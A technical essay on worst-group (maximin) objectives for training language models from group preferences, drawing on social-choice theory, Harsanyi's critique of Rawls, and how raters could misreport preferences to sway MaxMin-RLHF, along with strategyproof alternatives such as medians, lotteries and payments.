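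Whether the worst-off group gets a veto thus depends partly on what the developer is willing to compare. d'Aspremont and Gevers collect several theorems of this kind. In the table, a level is how well off a group is under an option, and a gain is how much a group's score rises when one option replaces another. All the rules favour any option that every group prefers, and all but the one in the top row treat groups alike. The rules do not settle ties in the deciding scores.

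| What the rule may compare across groups | What decides |
|---|---|
| Neither levels nor gains | One fixed group |
| Gains only | The average over all groups |
| Levels only | One fixed rank |
| Levels and gains, but not the gaps between groups under one option | The total over a fixed set of ranks |

Learned rewards have no natural zero, so even if a unit of reward means the same to every group, only gains in reward can be compared across groups. This is a difficulty for worst-group objectives, because a rule that treats groups alike and ignores arbitrary zero points has to use the average.

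John Milnor argued for this by comparing two options with the same total, one with scores of 0.9 and 0.2 and the other with 0.3 and 0.8. Since the rule treats groups alike, we can sort the scores to get (0.2, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.8). Since the rule also ignores each group's zero point, we can subtract 0.2 from the first score in each pair and 0.8 from the second, leaving (0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0). Sorting again makes the pairs identical, so the original options are equally good under the rule.

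### Leximin

Maximin compares only the lowest scores and is indifferent when they tie. Leximin breaks these ties by comparing the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, and so on. d'Aspremont (1985) concentrates on leximin in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings* because Rawls's principle alone does not rank every pair of options.

Suppose a response C gives the nine groups 0.6 and the tenth 0.3. Maximin ranks B and C equally, while leximin ranks C higher. Leximin therefore avoids pointless losses, but the tenth group can still block A because leximin ranks B above it. Leximin would even rank C below a response that gave all ten groups 0.301. Exact ties between learned scores are rare, so leximin would seldom change which single response wins. It could matter more for a group-aware policy, where it would reward giving the nine groups A once the tenth had its best answer.

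Leximin can also restore a veto that a group loses under maximin. Suppose an eleventh group scores every response at 0.1. The minimum is then 0.1 whatever the policy does, so maximin ranks all policies equally and the tenth group loses its veto. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the next-lowest score, which is the tenth group's, so that group can again block what the others want.

d’Aspremont and Gevers call the underlying requirement separability: a group that scores two options the same should not affect the choice between them. They report a theorem that leaves little room for compromise once a rule satisfies it. With more than two groups, suppose that the rule also favours any change that helps someone and hurts nobody, that no group always overrides another, and that only relative positions on a common scale matter. Apart from ties, the rule must then be leximin, its mirror image favouring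 the best off, or a weighted average. Anyone who wants something in between has to let unaffected groups influence the choice, or treat some scores as meaningful in absolute terms.

### Electing the option that fewest voters rank last

In voting theory, "veto" is the rule that elects the option the fewest voters rank last. Armstrong and Mattei (2026) link this rule to worst-group objectives in *Optimal Voting*. They studied positional scoring rules, which give each option points for its place in each voter's ranking and elect the option with the most points. They prove that, as the number of voters grows, the veto rule is the best of these for expected egalitarian welfare, the expected utility of the worst-off voter.

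The proof assumes that each voter's utility for each option is an independent draw from one distribution shared by all voters and options. It also assumes that rankings have no ties, average utility is finite, and the distribution has a smooth, positive density at its lowest possible value, as a uniform distribution does. With $n$ voters, no rule based on rankings can beat the veto rule by more than order $1/n^2$, while every other positional scoring rule falls short of the veto rule by order $1/n^{3/2}$. In 2011, José Apesteguia and colleagues had already shown that, for a finite number of voters, the exactly optimal rule is not a positional scoring rule.

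The result works because an option's lowest utility almost always comes from someone who ranks it last. If $K$ voters rank an option last out of $m$, the lowest of their utilities for it is the lowest of $mK$ independent draws. For a uniform distribution from 0 to 1, this averages

$$\frac{1}{mK+1}.$$

With three options and 300 voters, an option with 90 last places would average about 0.0037 on this measure, and one with 110 would average about 0.0030. The veto rule ranks them correctly, but choosing the better one gains very little, because with so many independent voters, each option is almost certain to have someone who hates it.

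Despite its name, the veto rule doesn't give any one group a veto. It picks the option that the fewest voters rank last, and here each of the ten groups counts as one voter. Nine rank A first, B second and the status quo last, while the tenth ranks B first, the status quo second and A last. No group ranks B last, so B wins, as it does under the worst-group objective. If the status quo is removed, nine groups rank B last and only one ranks A last, so A wins. With two options, the veto rule is the same as majority rule, whereas the worst-group objective still picks B.

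The independence assumption also excludes groups that are consistently worse off, which are the ones worst-group objectives are meant to help. In addition, ten groups are far from the limit of infinitely many voters. The theorem therefore gives little support to a training objective that lets one group decide.

Ordinary reward learning is not a dependable alternative, even though it tends to favour compromises, as Halpern and colleagues describe. In the ten-group example, A has the highest Borda score even though the tenth group ranks it last. A randomly chosen group prefers A to a randomly chosen alternative 90% of the time, compared with 55% for B.

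Armstrong and Mattei also consider rules that draw the winner at random, with each option's chance proportional to its points. If voters' utilities are independent and no option is favoured in advance, the best such rule for the worst-off voter is to pick a voter at random and elect that voter's favourite. Caiata and colleagues recommend this same equal-share lottery on other grounds. In Armstrong and Mattei's simulations, with 100 voters and 20 options, randomised rules improved on a random winner much less than deterministic rules did.

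### What Rawls applied the rule to

A worst-group objective should sometimes block a popular response. Suppose response A insults the tenth group or gives its members dangerous medical advice. The other nine groups' preference for A wouldn't justify choosing it, but the average objective would still favor it.

Suppose instead that A merely uses bullet points, which the tenth group finds slightly irritating. That group's scores are low mainly because the model handles its dialect badly, and the bullet points lower them a little further. The scores could be the same as before, and the objective would again block A, because it depends on how badly off a group is, whether or not the response is the main cause.

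Rawls used the rule more narrowly. He applied it to a society's basic institutions and to what he called primary goods, which include opportunities, income and wealth, and which any rational person presumably wants whatever their other aims. He did not apply it to how well people's preferences are satisfied. Drawing on Sen, d’Aspremont and Gevers explain that, on this view, equalising welfare would mean interfering in matters that are people's own responsibility. D’Aspremont also notes that Rawls's theory seems opposed to judging options by utility alone. In a 1974 article, Rawls added that his criterion wasn't meant for small-scale situations, such as how a doctor should treat patients.

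This restriction considerably weakens the appeal to Rawls. A response's tone or format is not a basic institution, and under his version of the rule a group could not gain a veto by being hard to please. Access to accurate information about voting or legal rights is closer to what he had in mind, and a worst-group rule seems easier to defend there.

d’Aspremont and Gevers draw a related distinction between political decisions, which must take people's preferences as they are, and ethical evaluation, where an observer can select the information that matters. Worst-group preference learning combines the two rather uncomfortably. It takes raters' preferences as they come, like an election, and then applies a criterion that Rawls intended for a selected list of goods. A developer could follow him more closely by asking raters separately whether a response is accurate, usable and free of insults,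 applying the worst-group rule to those answers, and averaging everything else.

### Floors, softer objectives and excluded preferences

Another way to limit the veto is to guarantee every group a minimum score and then maximise the average:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{g=1}^{K} F_g(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad F_g(\pi) \ge c \text{ for every group } g.$$

Here $K$ is the number of groups, $F_g(\pi)$ is the score of group $g$, and $c$ is the floor. A group can then block only changes that would push its score below $c$. Mixing A and B is now useful, although it did nothing under the worst-group objective.

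| Floor | Policy answers A | Each of nine groups | Tenth group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100% | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| 0.28 | 20% | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| 0.30 | 0% | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Setting the floor at the status quo leaves the tenth group no worse off than before and raises the other nine from 0.25 to 0.625. If the floor is above 0.3, no policy can satisfy every group. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) handles this by stating the worst-case objective as a requirement that every score reach $c$, and training the policy to come as close as possible to meeting it. When $c$ is the highest level that all the scores can reach together, this is essentially MaxMin-RLHF. Lower floors leave room for other goals, though the method doesn't itself maximise the average above the floor.

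The developer still has to choose the floor and can't determine it from the comparisons. Tying it to each group's current score creates new vetoes. A group that scores 0.9 under the starting model could block any change that lowered its score to 0.89, even if every other group were at 0.1. An absolute floor avoids this, but it requires scores whose absolute values are meaningful. Floors on average scores can also miss rare harm, since a group that scores 0.9 on 99% of prompts and 0 on the rest still averages 0.89. To prevent serious harm, a developer would need separate limits on the prompts where it could occur.

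Softer objectives keep some priority for the worst off without making it absolute. Xiong and Singh use power means, which for equally weighted groups take the form

$$\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{g=1}^{K} F_g^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

The power mean of the groups' scores equals the average at $p = 1$ and approaches the minimum as $p$ falls toward minus infinity. In a choice between the pure responses A and B, the tenth group's preferred response wins only when $p$ is below about −4.2. Power means require positive scores on a scale with a meaningful zero.

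Weighting groups by rank, which d'Aspremont and Gevers also describe, requires the groups to share a zero point, but that point doesn't have to mean anything in itself. If the other nine groups share the remaining weight equally, the lowest group needs about 85% of the total to block A. Capping group weight to limit attackers would therefore also prevent this sincere veto.

None of these changes accounts for why a group objects. Suppose the tenth group scores A low because A treats another group with respect. If this makes the tenth group the worst off, a worst-group objective lets it block A out of hostility. A developer could exclude preferences to harm others, for instance by asking raters only how well a response serves them and ignoring what they want other people to be told. But that would also discard the tenth group's objection to giving other people instructions for harassing its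 members. Asking raters for their reasons would help separate hostile objections from self-protective ones, although some cases would remain disputed. A religious group that objects to a joke about its beliefs may be protecting itself from contempt or trying to silence its critics, and the developer would have to decide which objections count.

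## Why raters gain by misreporting their preferences

A procedure is strategyproof if no rater can gain by reporting false preferences, whatever the other raters report. Worst-group objectives are not strategyproof. Training serves whichever group seems worst off, so a group gains by exaggerating how much it suffers under the outcome it dislikes. A group that does this differs both from a hostile group and from one that sincerely vetoes an outcome.

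### Moving the midpoint

Suppose two groups disagree about how formal a model's answers should be. On a numerical scale, group 1's ideal is 0 and group 2's is 1, and each group's loss is the distance between its ideal and the level the developer chooses. The developer minimises the larger loss by choosing 0.5. Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013), in *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money*, point out that if group 2 claims an ideal of 2, the midpoint moves to 1, which is group 2's true ideal. Group 2's true loss falls from 0.5 to 0, while group 1's rises from 0.5 to 1.

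Group 2 doesn't need to know exactly where group 1 stands, because any claim between 1 and 3 brings the choice closer to group 2's ideal than the truth would. Group 1 can retaliate by claiming −2, which moves the midpoint back to 0, and group 2 then has to claim 4 to get its ideal again. On an unlimited scale this never ends. A limited scale ends it, though not necessarily at the choice honest reports would give, because the group closer to the middle of the scale has more room to exaggerate. If the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the ideals are 2 and 4, honest reports give 3. But group 1 can't claim less than 0, so group 2 can secure its ideal of 4 by claiming 8.

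A developer could remove the incentive to misreport by giving up some protection for the worst-off group. Always choosing the lowest reported ideal is strategyproof, because the group that reports it already has what it wants, and any other group can change the choice only by moving it further from its own ideal. In the example, this rule chooses 0, which doubles the largest distance by leaving group 2 at 1 instead of 0.5. Procaccia and Tennenholtz prove that no strategyproof method without randomness can guarantee a factor smaller than two.

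Suppose a method chooses 0.6 when group 1 reports an ideal of 0 and group 2 reports an ideal of 1. If group 2's ideal were really 0.6, it could get that outcome by claiming 1. To remove this incentive to misreport, the method has to choose 0.6 when group 2 honestly reports 0.6. That leaves group 1 at a distance of 0.6 from its ideal, when the midpoint would have left both groups 0.3 from theirs. The same reasoning works for any other starting choice.

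A lottery that chooses the midpoint half the time, and the lowest and highest reports a quarter of the time each, lowers the factor to 1.5. Procaccia and Tennenholtz prove that no strategyproof lottery can do better. If group 2 reports 2 instead of its ideal of 1, the midpoint moves 0.5 closer to that ideal, but the highest report moves 1 away from it. The gain and the loss cancel because the midpoint is twice as likely to be chosen.

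### How one rater manipulates MaxMin-RLHF

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with two raters and two responses to prove that MaxMin-RLHF is manipulable. Each response has two features, and each rater scores a response by multiplying each feature by her weight for it and adding the results. Response a has features (1/2, 1/2) and response b has (3/4, 0). Rater 1's true weights are (1, 0), so she cares only about the first feature, while rater 2's are (1/2, 1/2). Rater 1 misreports her weights as (1, −1), as if she disliked the second feature.

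| | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, true score | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Rater 1, reported score | 0 | 3/4 |
| Rater 2, true score | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Lowest score if rater 1 is honest | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Lowest score if rater 1 misreports | 0 | 3/8 |

If both raters are honest, the max-min rule picks a, and each rater gets 1/2. Rater 1's lie understates only her score for a. It makes the rule pick b, which raises her true score to 3/4 and lowers rater 2's to 3/8.

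The proof omits the drift penalty and considers only policies that always give the same response. If the policy can mix responses, the lie works less well, because the policy answers b only four times in seven and rater 1 gets 9/14, or about 0.64. She can do better by also understating her score for b. If she reports weights of (1/2, −1), her reported score never exceeds rater 2's under any mix, so the policy always answers b and she gets the full 3/4.

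Raters submit comparisons rather than weights, but this does little to protect the method from misreporting. Under the Bradley-Terry model, rater 1 would pick b over a 56% of the time if she answered honestly. To pass for someone with weights (1, −1), she has to pick b 68% of the time and show a similar dislike of the second feature in other comparisons, and no single choice would look suspicious.

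Rescaling each group's scores to run from 0 to 1 limits exaggeration but doesn't prevent it. Suppose group 1 scores response A at 1, B at 0 and a compromise C at 0.6, while group 2 scores A at 0, B at 1 and C at 0.6. The max-min policy always answers C. If group 1 instead reports a score of 0.45 for C, the policy answers A 13% of the time and C the rest. Group 1's true score rises to 0.65 and group 2's falls to 0.52. But exaggerating too much lowers group 1's true score. If it reports 0.3 for C, the policy stops answering C and splits its answers evenly between A and B, which leaves both groups with 0.5.

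### What any strategyproof method can lose

Raters can also gain by misreporting under objectives other than worst-group ones. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that if a voting rule without randomness can elect any of three or more options, then either one fixed voter always decides or some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use this theorem to bound what a strategyproof training method can achieve. Suppose each of $k$ raters scores her favourite response at 1, her second choice just below 1, and everything else near 0. On such scores, a strategyproof method that picks a single response behaves like a strategyproof voting rule, so it must either always pick one fixed rater's favourite or choose between two fixed responses. Suppose it picks rater 1's favourite, and her second choice is everyone else's favourite. The chosen response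 has an average score of about $1/k$, or 0.01 with 100 raters, while her second choice would have averaged nearly 1. Choosing between two fixed responses can also give a low average, since every rater might score both near 0.

This is a worst case, and it is measured by average welfare, which a worst-group objective doesn't try to maximise. The same example looks even worse when judged by the worst-off rater, because rater 1's favourite gives everyone else about 0, while her second choice would have given every rater nearly 1. The formality example allowed a much better guarantee because each group there always prefers a level closer to its ideal.

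Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the $1/k$ limit to methods that randomise, but their proof has a gap. They assume that every strategyproof lottery is a mixture of rules that follow one rater's favourite and rules limited to two options. A developer could instead draw a rater at random and toss a coin between her two favourite responses. No rater can gain by misreporting under this lottery, and it achieves about half of the best average in the example they use for lotteries. The limit may well hold anyway, since this lottery would do badly in an example where every rater has two private favourites and ranks the shared option third.

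In the same paper, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic rater can destroy almost all of the average welfare under Pessimistic Social Welfare, which maximises a cautious estimate of average welfare. They do not prove it for MaxMin-RLHF. In their example, one rater claims to care enormously about a feature that matters to nobody. This works because each honest rater has only a small stake in the outcome, so a single permitted claim can outweigh all of them together.

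Under the max-min rule, suppose every rater scores A at 0.9, while rater 1 scores B at 0.91 and everyone else scores it at 0.02. If all raters report honestly, the policy always answers A, even if it can mix the two answers. If rater 1 instead reports 0 for A and 0.01 for B, she appears worst off under every mix, so the rule maximizes her reported score by always choosing B. Her true score rises by 0.01, while everyone else's falls by 0.88.

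### Averages, medians and random raters

In an example by Conitzer and colleagues, three people rate a response from 0 to 10, and each wants the final rating to be as close as possible to her own opinion. Their honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6. Conitzer and colleagues compare the average with the median, and the table adds the worst-group rule and a random draw. To compare the incentives, it shows what happens under each rule when the first rater reports 0 instead of 3.

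| Rule | Honest result | Result after the lie | Her distance from 3, honest | Her distance from 3, after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Worst-group (midpoint of the extremes) | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Median | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Rating of a random rater | 3 or 6 | 0 or 6 | 2 on average | 3 on average |

Raters gain by lying under both the average and the worst-group rule, but a single lie can shift the worst-group result much more. If a hundred people rated the response at 6 and one person reported 0 instead of a true rating of 3, the average would fall only from 5.97 to 5.94, while the midpoint used by the worst-group rule would fall from 4.5 to 3.

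MaxMin-RLHF usually fits one reward model to each group of raters, so a single rater in a group of a thousand can barely shift it. The incentive to misreport is therefore strongest for very small groups and for groups whose members can coordinate, such as a professional association or a political organisation.

The median resists manipulation because a rater can move it only by reporting a rating on the other side of it, which pushes it away from her. It also minimises the total distance to everyone's ideal. The outlier ends up 3 away from the median, instead of 1.5 away from the midpoint. However, any choice between the extremes leaves the worst-off rater at most twice as far away as the midpoint would, and on a single scale no strategyproof method without randomness can guarantee a smaller factor. Procaccia and Tennenholtz show that minimising the total distance is no longer strategyproof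 when the developer may choose two points and each person uses the nearer one.

Caiata and colleagues recommend an equal-share lottery, also known as random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of a randomly drawn rater. It is strategyproof for any kind of preference, because a rater's report matters only if she is drawn, and she then gets her favourite option by reporting truthfully. If no score is negative, the lottery achieves at least $1/k$ of the best average welfare.

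Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that the guarantee disappears when scores can be negative. Suppose nine raters score a response at 0.1, a tenth scores it at −1, and everyone scores the alternative at 0. The response lowers average welfare, but random dictatorship, which lets a randomly chosen rater decide, would select it nine times in ten. Such cases may be uncommon in practice. When Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted preferences to people's choices about kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and chatbot responses, random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best possible average welfare in all four. But some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data were worse off than if the model had picked responses at random.

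Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that ordinary training on pooled comparisons can become strategyproof, provided that each rater always picks the response she prefers and the model in effect gives each response as often as raters picked it, which amounts to following a random rater. The usual policy stage doesn't keep these proportions, because it turns a small lead in reward into a near-certain win. With several candidate responses, pooled training also tends to rank them by Borda score, so a rater can help her favourite by placing its main rival below responses she likes less. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites earlier work on this incentive and suggests minimax-regret rules as a less manipulable alternative. But in the formality example, each group's lowest achievable loss is zero, so its regret equals its distance from the chosen level, and the same lie works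 under minimax regret.

Medians and random draws resist exaggeration because they don't depend on how strongly anyone feels. A worst-group objective must depend on this, because the developer has to know how badly off each group is to find the worst-off one. Groups therefore gain by misreporting how badly off they are.

### Medians of learned preferences

Kleine Buening and colleagues adapt the median to preference learning. Their method, the pessimistic median, proceeds as follows:

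1. Fit a set of feature weights to each rater's comparisons, and work out a range of weights that are plausible given the data.
2. For every combination of plausible weights, take the median across raters separately for each feature.
3. Choose the policy that scores highest under the least favourable of these medians.

If the developer knew everyone's reported weights exactly, no rater could gain by lying. With finite data, errors in estimating the weights can change the median, so a small incentive remains. With high probability, rater $i$ can gain at most a constant times

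$$\kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons per rater, $d$ the number of features and $\delta$ the permitted chance of failure. The factor $\kappa_i$ is smaller when the rater's comparisons cover everything a policy might do. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound.

The guarantee depends on the strong assumption that the policy can set every feature independently of the others. A developer could then choose length, tone and level of detail separately. In real responses, though, adding detail usually adds length. When features are linked in this way, a rater may get a result she prefers on one feature by misreporting her preference on another.

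Kleine Buening and colleagues also claim that the method approaches the best average welfare as raters and comparisons accumulate. Their proof assumes that the median weight approaches the average weight, which need not hold when the population is lopsided. If 80% of raters give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 20% give it a weight of 1, the average is 0.12 and the median is −0.1, however many raters there are. The method would then minimise the feature, although maximising it would give the best average welfare. This would hurt a minority with strong preferences, the group that worst-group objectives are supposed to protect.

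### Payments

Charging raters for their influence can remove the gain from misreporting while keeping the worst-group objective. For the formality example, Procaccia and Tennenholtz propose that each group pay the distance between the level chosen with its report and the level that would have been chosen without it. Without group 2, the choice would be 0. An honest report moves it to 0.5, so group 2 pays 0.5 and is 0.5 from its ideal, for a total loss of 1. If group 2 claims 2 instead, it gets its ideal level but pays 1, so its total loss is the same. No report can bring the total below 1, because the payment and the remaining distance must add up to at least the distance from 0 to group 2's ideal.

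Awkwardly, the minority has to pay for its own protection. With ratings of 3, 6 and 6, the dissenting rater moves the midpoint from 6 to 4.5 and owes 1.5. Removing either of the other two raters wouldn't change the midpoint, so they owe nothing. A developer could soften this by giving every rater a flat fee and deducting the charge from it, but dissenters would still earn less than people who agree with the majority.

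Evidence from language models concerns training that maximises total welfare, minus a penalty for drift. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers organisations that share one model, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports its reward model and its size. Without payments, any group that assigns some value to every response, but not the same value to all, can gain by understating the value of its least favourite, even though the developer normalises everyone's rewards. A version of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment removes this incentive by charging each group for the welfare that others lose because it participates. Honest reporting of both preferences and size then becomes the best strategy. Experiments that trained real language models confirmed that groups can profit from lying and that the payments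 remove the incentive.

These payments require groups to put a monetary value on a better model, and the result is fair only if they value money equally. Those conditions are plausible for hospital departments sharing a bill, but much less so for a cross-section of the public, where a wealthy group could afford more influence. Collecting the money is also hard. *Users as Annotators* (2025), which proposes learning from the choices of ordinary chatbot users, notes that contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers are infeasible when users are anonymous.

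Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, adjust each rater's weight over time instead of charging them. In their model, this secures truthful feedback and lets the system identify the most accurate rater. Its total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, whereas that of plain averaging grows in proportion to $T$. Accuracy is a sensible standard for factual questions, but it can't single out a best rater when groups want different things.

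### Limiting what a lie can gain

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, accept some manipulation and limit its effect. Let $w$ be the share of raters whose favourite is a particular response. Whatever these raters report, the policy may give that response with a probability of at most

$$\gamma_1 w + \gamma_2, \qquad \gamma_1 > 0, \quad \gamma_1 + \gamma_2 = 1.$$

With $\gamma_1 = 1$, a group of 10% of raters can get its favourite at most 10% of the time. With $\gamma_1 = 0.5$, the limit is 55%, so the guarantee can be loose. A max-min objective has no such limit, since even 1% of raters can decide the outcome.

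Random dictatorship meets the strictest version of the bound, but Kim and colleagues show that developers can't implement it from pooled comparisons. Suppose half of the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pairwise comparison is a tie, as it would be if half ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. A random rater's favourite is never B in the first population and is B half the time in the second, but the pooled data are identical. Kim and colleagues' method works out which population shares are consistent with the comparisons and builds a policy from those. This keeps a group from becoming heavily over-represented, but individual raters may still gain by lying, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

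A group-aware policy removes most of the incentive to misreport if each group cares only about the answers it receives, because a group that misreports mainly gets worse answers. Under the method of Ramesh and colleagues, a group could still try to attract training effort by raising its loss, but it would have to answer inconsistently, which would obscure the preferences it wants the policy to learn.

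### Whether raters misreport in practice

All of this shows that raters can gain by lying, not that they do lie. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* assumes, rather than observes, that raters are strategic once they understand how the developer combines their judgments. Sun and colleagues' experiments show that a group would benefit from a false report, but they don't test whether people would make one.

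*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two datasets of human feedback, PRISM and PluriHarms, and found that raters' inconsistency was systematic, leaning in particular directions. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. This is good evidence that recorded judgments can differ from what people want, but not that raters misreport on purpose.

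Strategic raters would need to know roughly what others want and how training uses their answers. Conitzer and colleagues note that ignorance of either may weaken the incentive to manipulate, but they compare relying on that ignorance to relying on obscurity for computer security. People may also manipulate badly. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024) reports a user study in which cognitive biases made people's attempts to influence an AI decision system less than fully rational. It also shows theoretically that such biases can help or hurt the organisation running the system. Most paid raters probably have little reason to manipulate training, since the finished model hardly affects them, but an organisation that a developer invites to speak for a community has much more at stake.

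The closest experiments on worst-group objectives come from classification, where people change their own features to get a favourable decision, as when someone opens extra credit accounts to raise a credit score. In *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification*, Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian (2024) trained classifiers to minimise the highest group error after these changes. They used four real datasets, covering crime rates, reoffending, credit risk and heart failure, and simulated the manipulation by giving each group a budget for changing its features.

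Minimax training that ignored manipulation did worst. Its highest group error was on average about 20% higher than the other methods' on three datasets and 50% higher on the heart data. A simple correction, which made the classifier stricter by the average manipulation budget, worked almost as well as the full method on most datasets when all groups had equal budgets, but it failed when budgets differed. When smaller groups had larger budgets, the correction's highest group error reached 2.17 times that of the full method on the heart data, 1.42 times on credit and 1.17 times on reoffending.

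Similarly, a uniform allowance for exaggeration in preference learning would probably fail if some groups are better organised than others. But Diana and colleagues make the learner's task much easier by assuming that it is given information on how hard it is for each group to manipulate, that people can't change their group, and that the training data contain everyone's true characteristics and the correct labels. A developer who suspects a group of exaggerating its preferences has only that group's own reports as evidence.

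## What protecting the worst-off group costs in overall quality

Even when every group reports honestly, protecting the worst-off one can make the model worse for everyone else. In the ten-group example, the worst-group objective ranks response B above response A because B raises the tenth group's score by 0.1, even though it lowers the average from 0.83 to 0.345. B would still rank higher if the tenth group gained only 0.001, or if there were a thousand other groups instead of nine. A pure worst-group rule favors any gain to the lowest group, however large the loss to the others, as long as no group falls below the old minimum.

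### Harsanyi's objection

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) attacked Rawls's difference principle for the losses it can impose on people who are better off. In one of his cases, society can fund either higher education for some of its most gifted members or a very expensive treatment that would slightly improve the condition of a person with a severe intellectual disability. The difference principle requires funding the treatment, no matter how many people lose their education or how much they want it.

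Another of Harsanyi's cases is less convincing. A doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with severe pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi thinks the difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is less fortunate. But if whoever goes untreated dies, the worst outcome is the same either way. Ranking outcomes by the lowest score therefore produces a tie, which leximin breaks in favor of the healthy patient. The education case doesn't have this problem, because the disabled person is worst off whatever society decides.

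One of Rawls's replies was that sacrificing the worst off for a greater total would treat them merely as a means to other people's ends. Harsanyi answered that denying someone a scarce resource doesn't use that person for anything. If it did, putting a trivial need ahead of a vital one would wrong the person with the vital need even more.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls also argued that such lopsided choices would hardly arise in a well-ordered society, where just institutions tie the prospects of the better off to those of the worst off. The economist Kenneth Arrow expected the two principles to agree in most real cases, but thought maximin would be unacceptable wherever they didn't. Harsanyi shared that view and believed that the principles disagree in some important cases. When Rawls later claimed that maximin applies only on a large scale, Harsanyi replied with a larger version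 of the doctor's problem, in which a health service must decide whether its staff should give priority to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill. In a major country, this decision affects several hundred thousand people.

One of Harsanyi's arguments against maximin has little bearing on model training. He pointed out that someone who judged every decision by its worst possible result could never take a job that required a flight, since the plane might crash. *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (Rawls, 1974) distinguishes maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty from maximin as a standard of fairness between people, and defends only the standard of fairness. A worst-group objective is also a standard for trading off groups of people, so it can be defensible even if maximin is a bad rule for choosing under uncertainty.

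The reply that lopsided cases are rare applies only partly to training. Some improvements help every group, such as fixing factual errors or following instructions more closely. But training continues after these are used up, and the remaining changes help some groups and hurt others. In the ten-group example with a drift penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, training on the worst-group objective led the model to answer A 27% of the time. The objective rules out raising this to 30%, which would lower the tenth group's score, including the penalty, by 0.00024 but raise each of the other nine groups' scores by about 0.020, over 80 times as much.

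When one group alone has the lowest score, giving up a little of that score can raise the other groups' scores much more. Training maximizes the lowest group's score, and near that maximum a small change to the model barely lowers it, while the other groups' scores may still be rising steeply. The trade is less lopsided when two or more groups tie for the lowest score, which Diana and colleagues say is the usual result when errors change continuously with the model. In the toy case of two opposed groups, one group's loss exactly equals the other's gain.

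Harsanyi conceded that maximin can be a useful approximation, for example when setting income tax, because it needs fewer detailed comparisons of how much different people gain. Preference learning mostly lacks this advantage. Income shows roughly who is worst off, but learned rewards have no natural zero, so a developer can compare gains more easily than levels.

### Conflict, capacity and ties

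The average can fall for three different reasons, and only one of them involves a real dispute between groups.

When groups want different answers, a shared policy can't satisfy all of them. If nine groups want A and the tenth wants B, more data or a larger network won't resolve the conflict.

Limited capacity can produce the same pattern even when nobody disagrees. For example, a very crude model might have to give all its answers the same length, $c$. Everyone wants length 0 for quick questions and length 1 for essays, and the loss is the squared distance from the right length. Quick questions make up 80% of group 1's prompts, essays make up 80% of group 2's, and group 1 supplies 90% of the data. Minimizing the average loss gives $c = 0.26$, with losses of 0.16 for group 1 and 0.45 for group 2. Minimizing the worst-group loss gives $c = 0.5$, where both groups have a loss of 0.25 and the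 average loss rises from 0.19 to 0.25. A model that could distinguish essays from quick questions would have no loss under either objective.

The third reason is that several policies can tie for the best worst-group score while their averages differ. In the ten-group example, a group-aware policy reaches the highest possible minimum whether it gives the first nine groups A or B, but the average is 0.84 with A and 0.345 with B. Training could therefore settle on B and lower the average by 0.495 without helping any group.

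Diana and colleagues remove this waste by breaking ties in favour of the lowest overall error. They minimise it subject to a limit $\gamma$ on every group's error, with $\gamma$ set to the lowest maximum that the models can achieve, or slightly higher to allow for a trade. In their algorithm, each group keeps a weight equal to its share of the data, $p_k$, plus an extra weight $\lambda_k$. After each round, the update is

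$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(\lambda_k + \eta\,(\epsilon_k - \gamma),\; 0\big),$$

where $\epsilon_k$ is the group's error and $\eta$ a step size. A group gains extra weight while its error is above the limit and loses it while its error is below. Because the share $p_k$ never disappears, the model still has a reason to improve for groups that are already within the limit. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than for the plain minimax method, though. With ten groups and a tolerance of 0.05, the plain method needs about 460 rounds of training and this one about 18 million. These are worst-case figures, and Diana and colleagues still traced trade-off curves with it on real data.

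### What the fairness experiments measured

One of those curves comes from a linear regression that predicts violent crime in 1,594 American communities, grouped by their largest racial group. Ordinary training produced the highest error for communities with a Black plurality and the lowest, a mean squared error of 0.005, for those with a white plurality. Minimax training reduced the highest group error to just under 0.02. The paper gives the starting value as 0.3, apparently a misprint for 0.03, since crime rates in this dataset run from 0 to 1 and always guessing 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25. Three of the groups ended with nearly equal errors, and the error for white-plurality communities stayed slightly lower.

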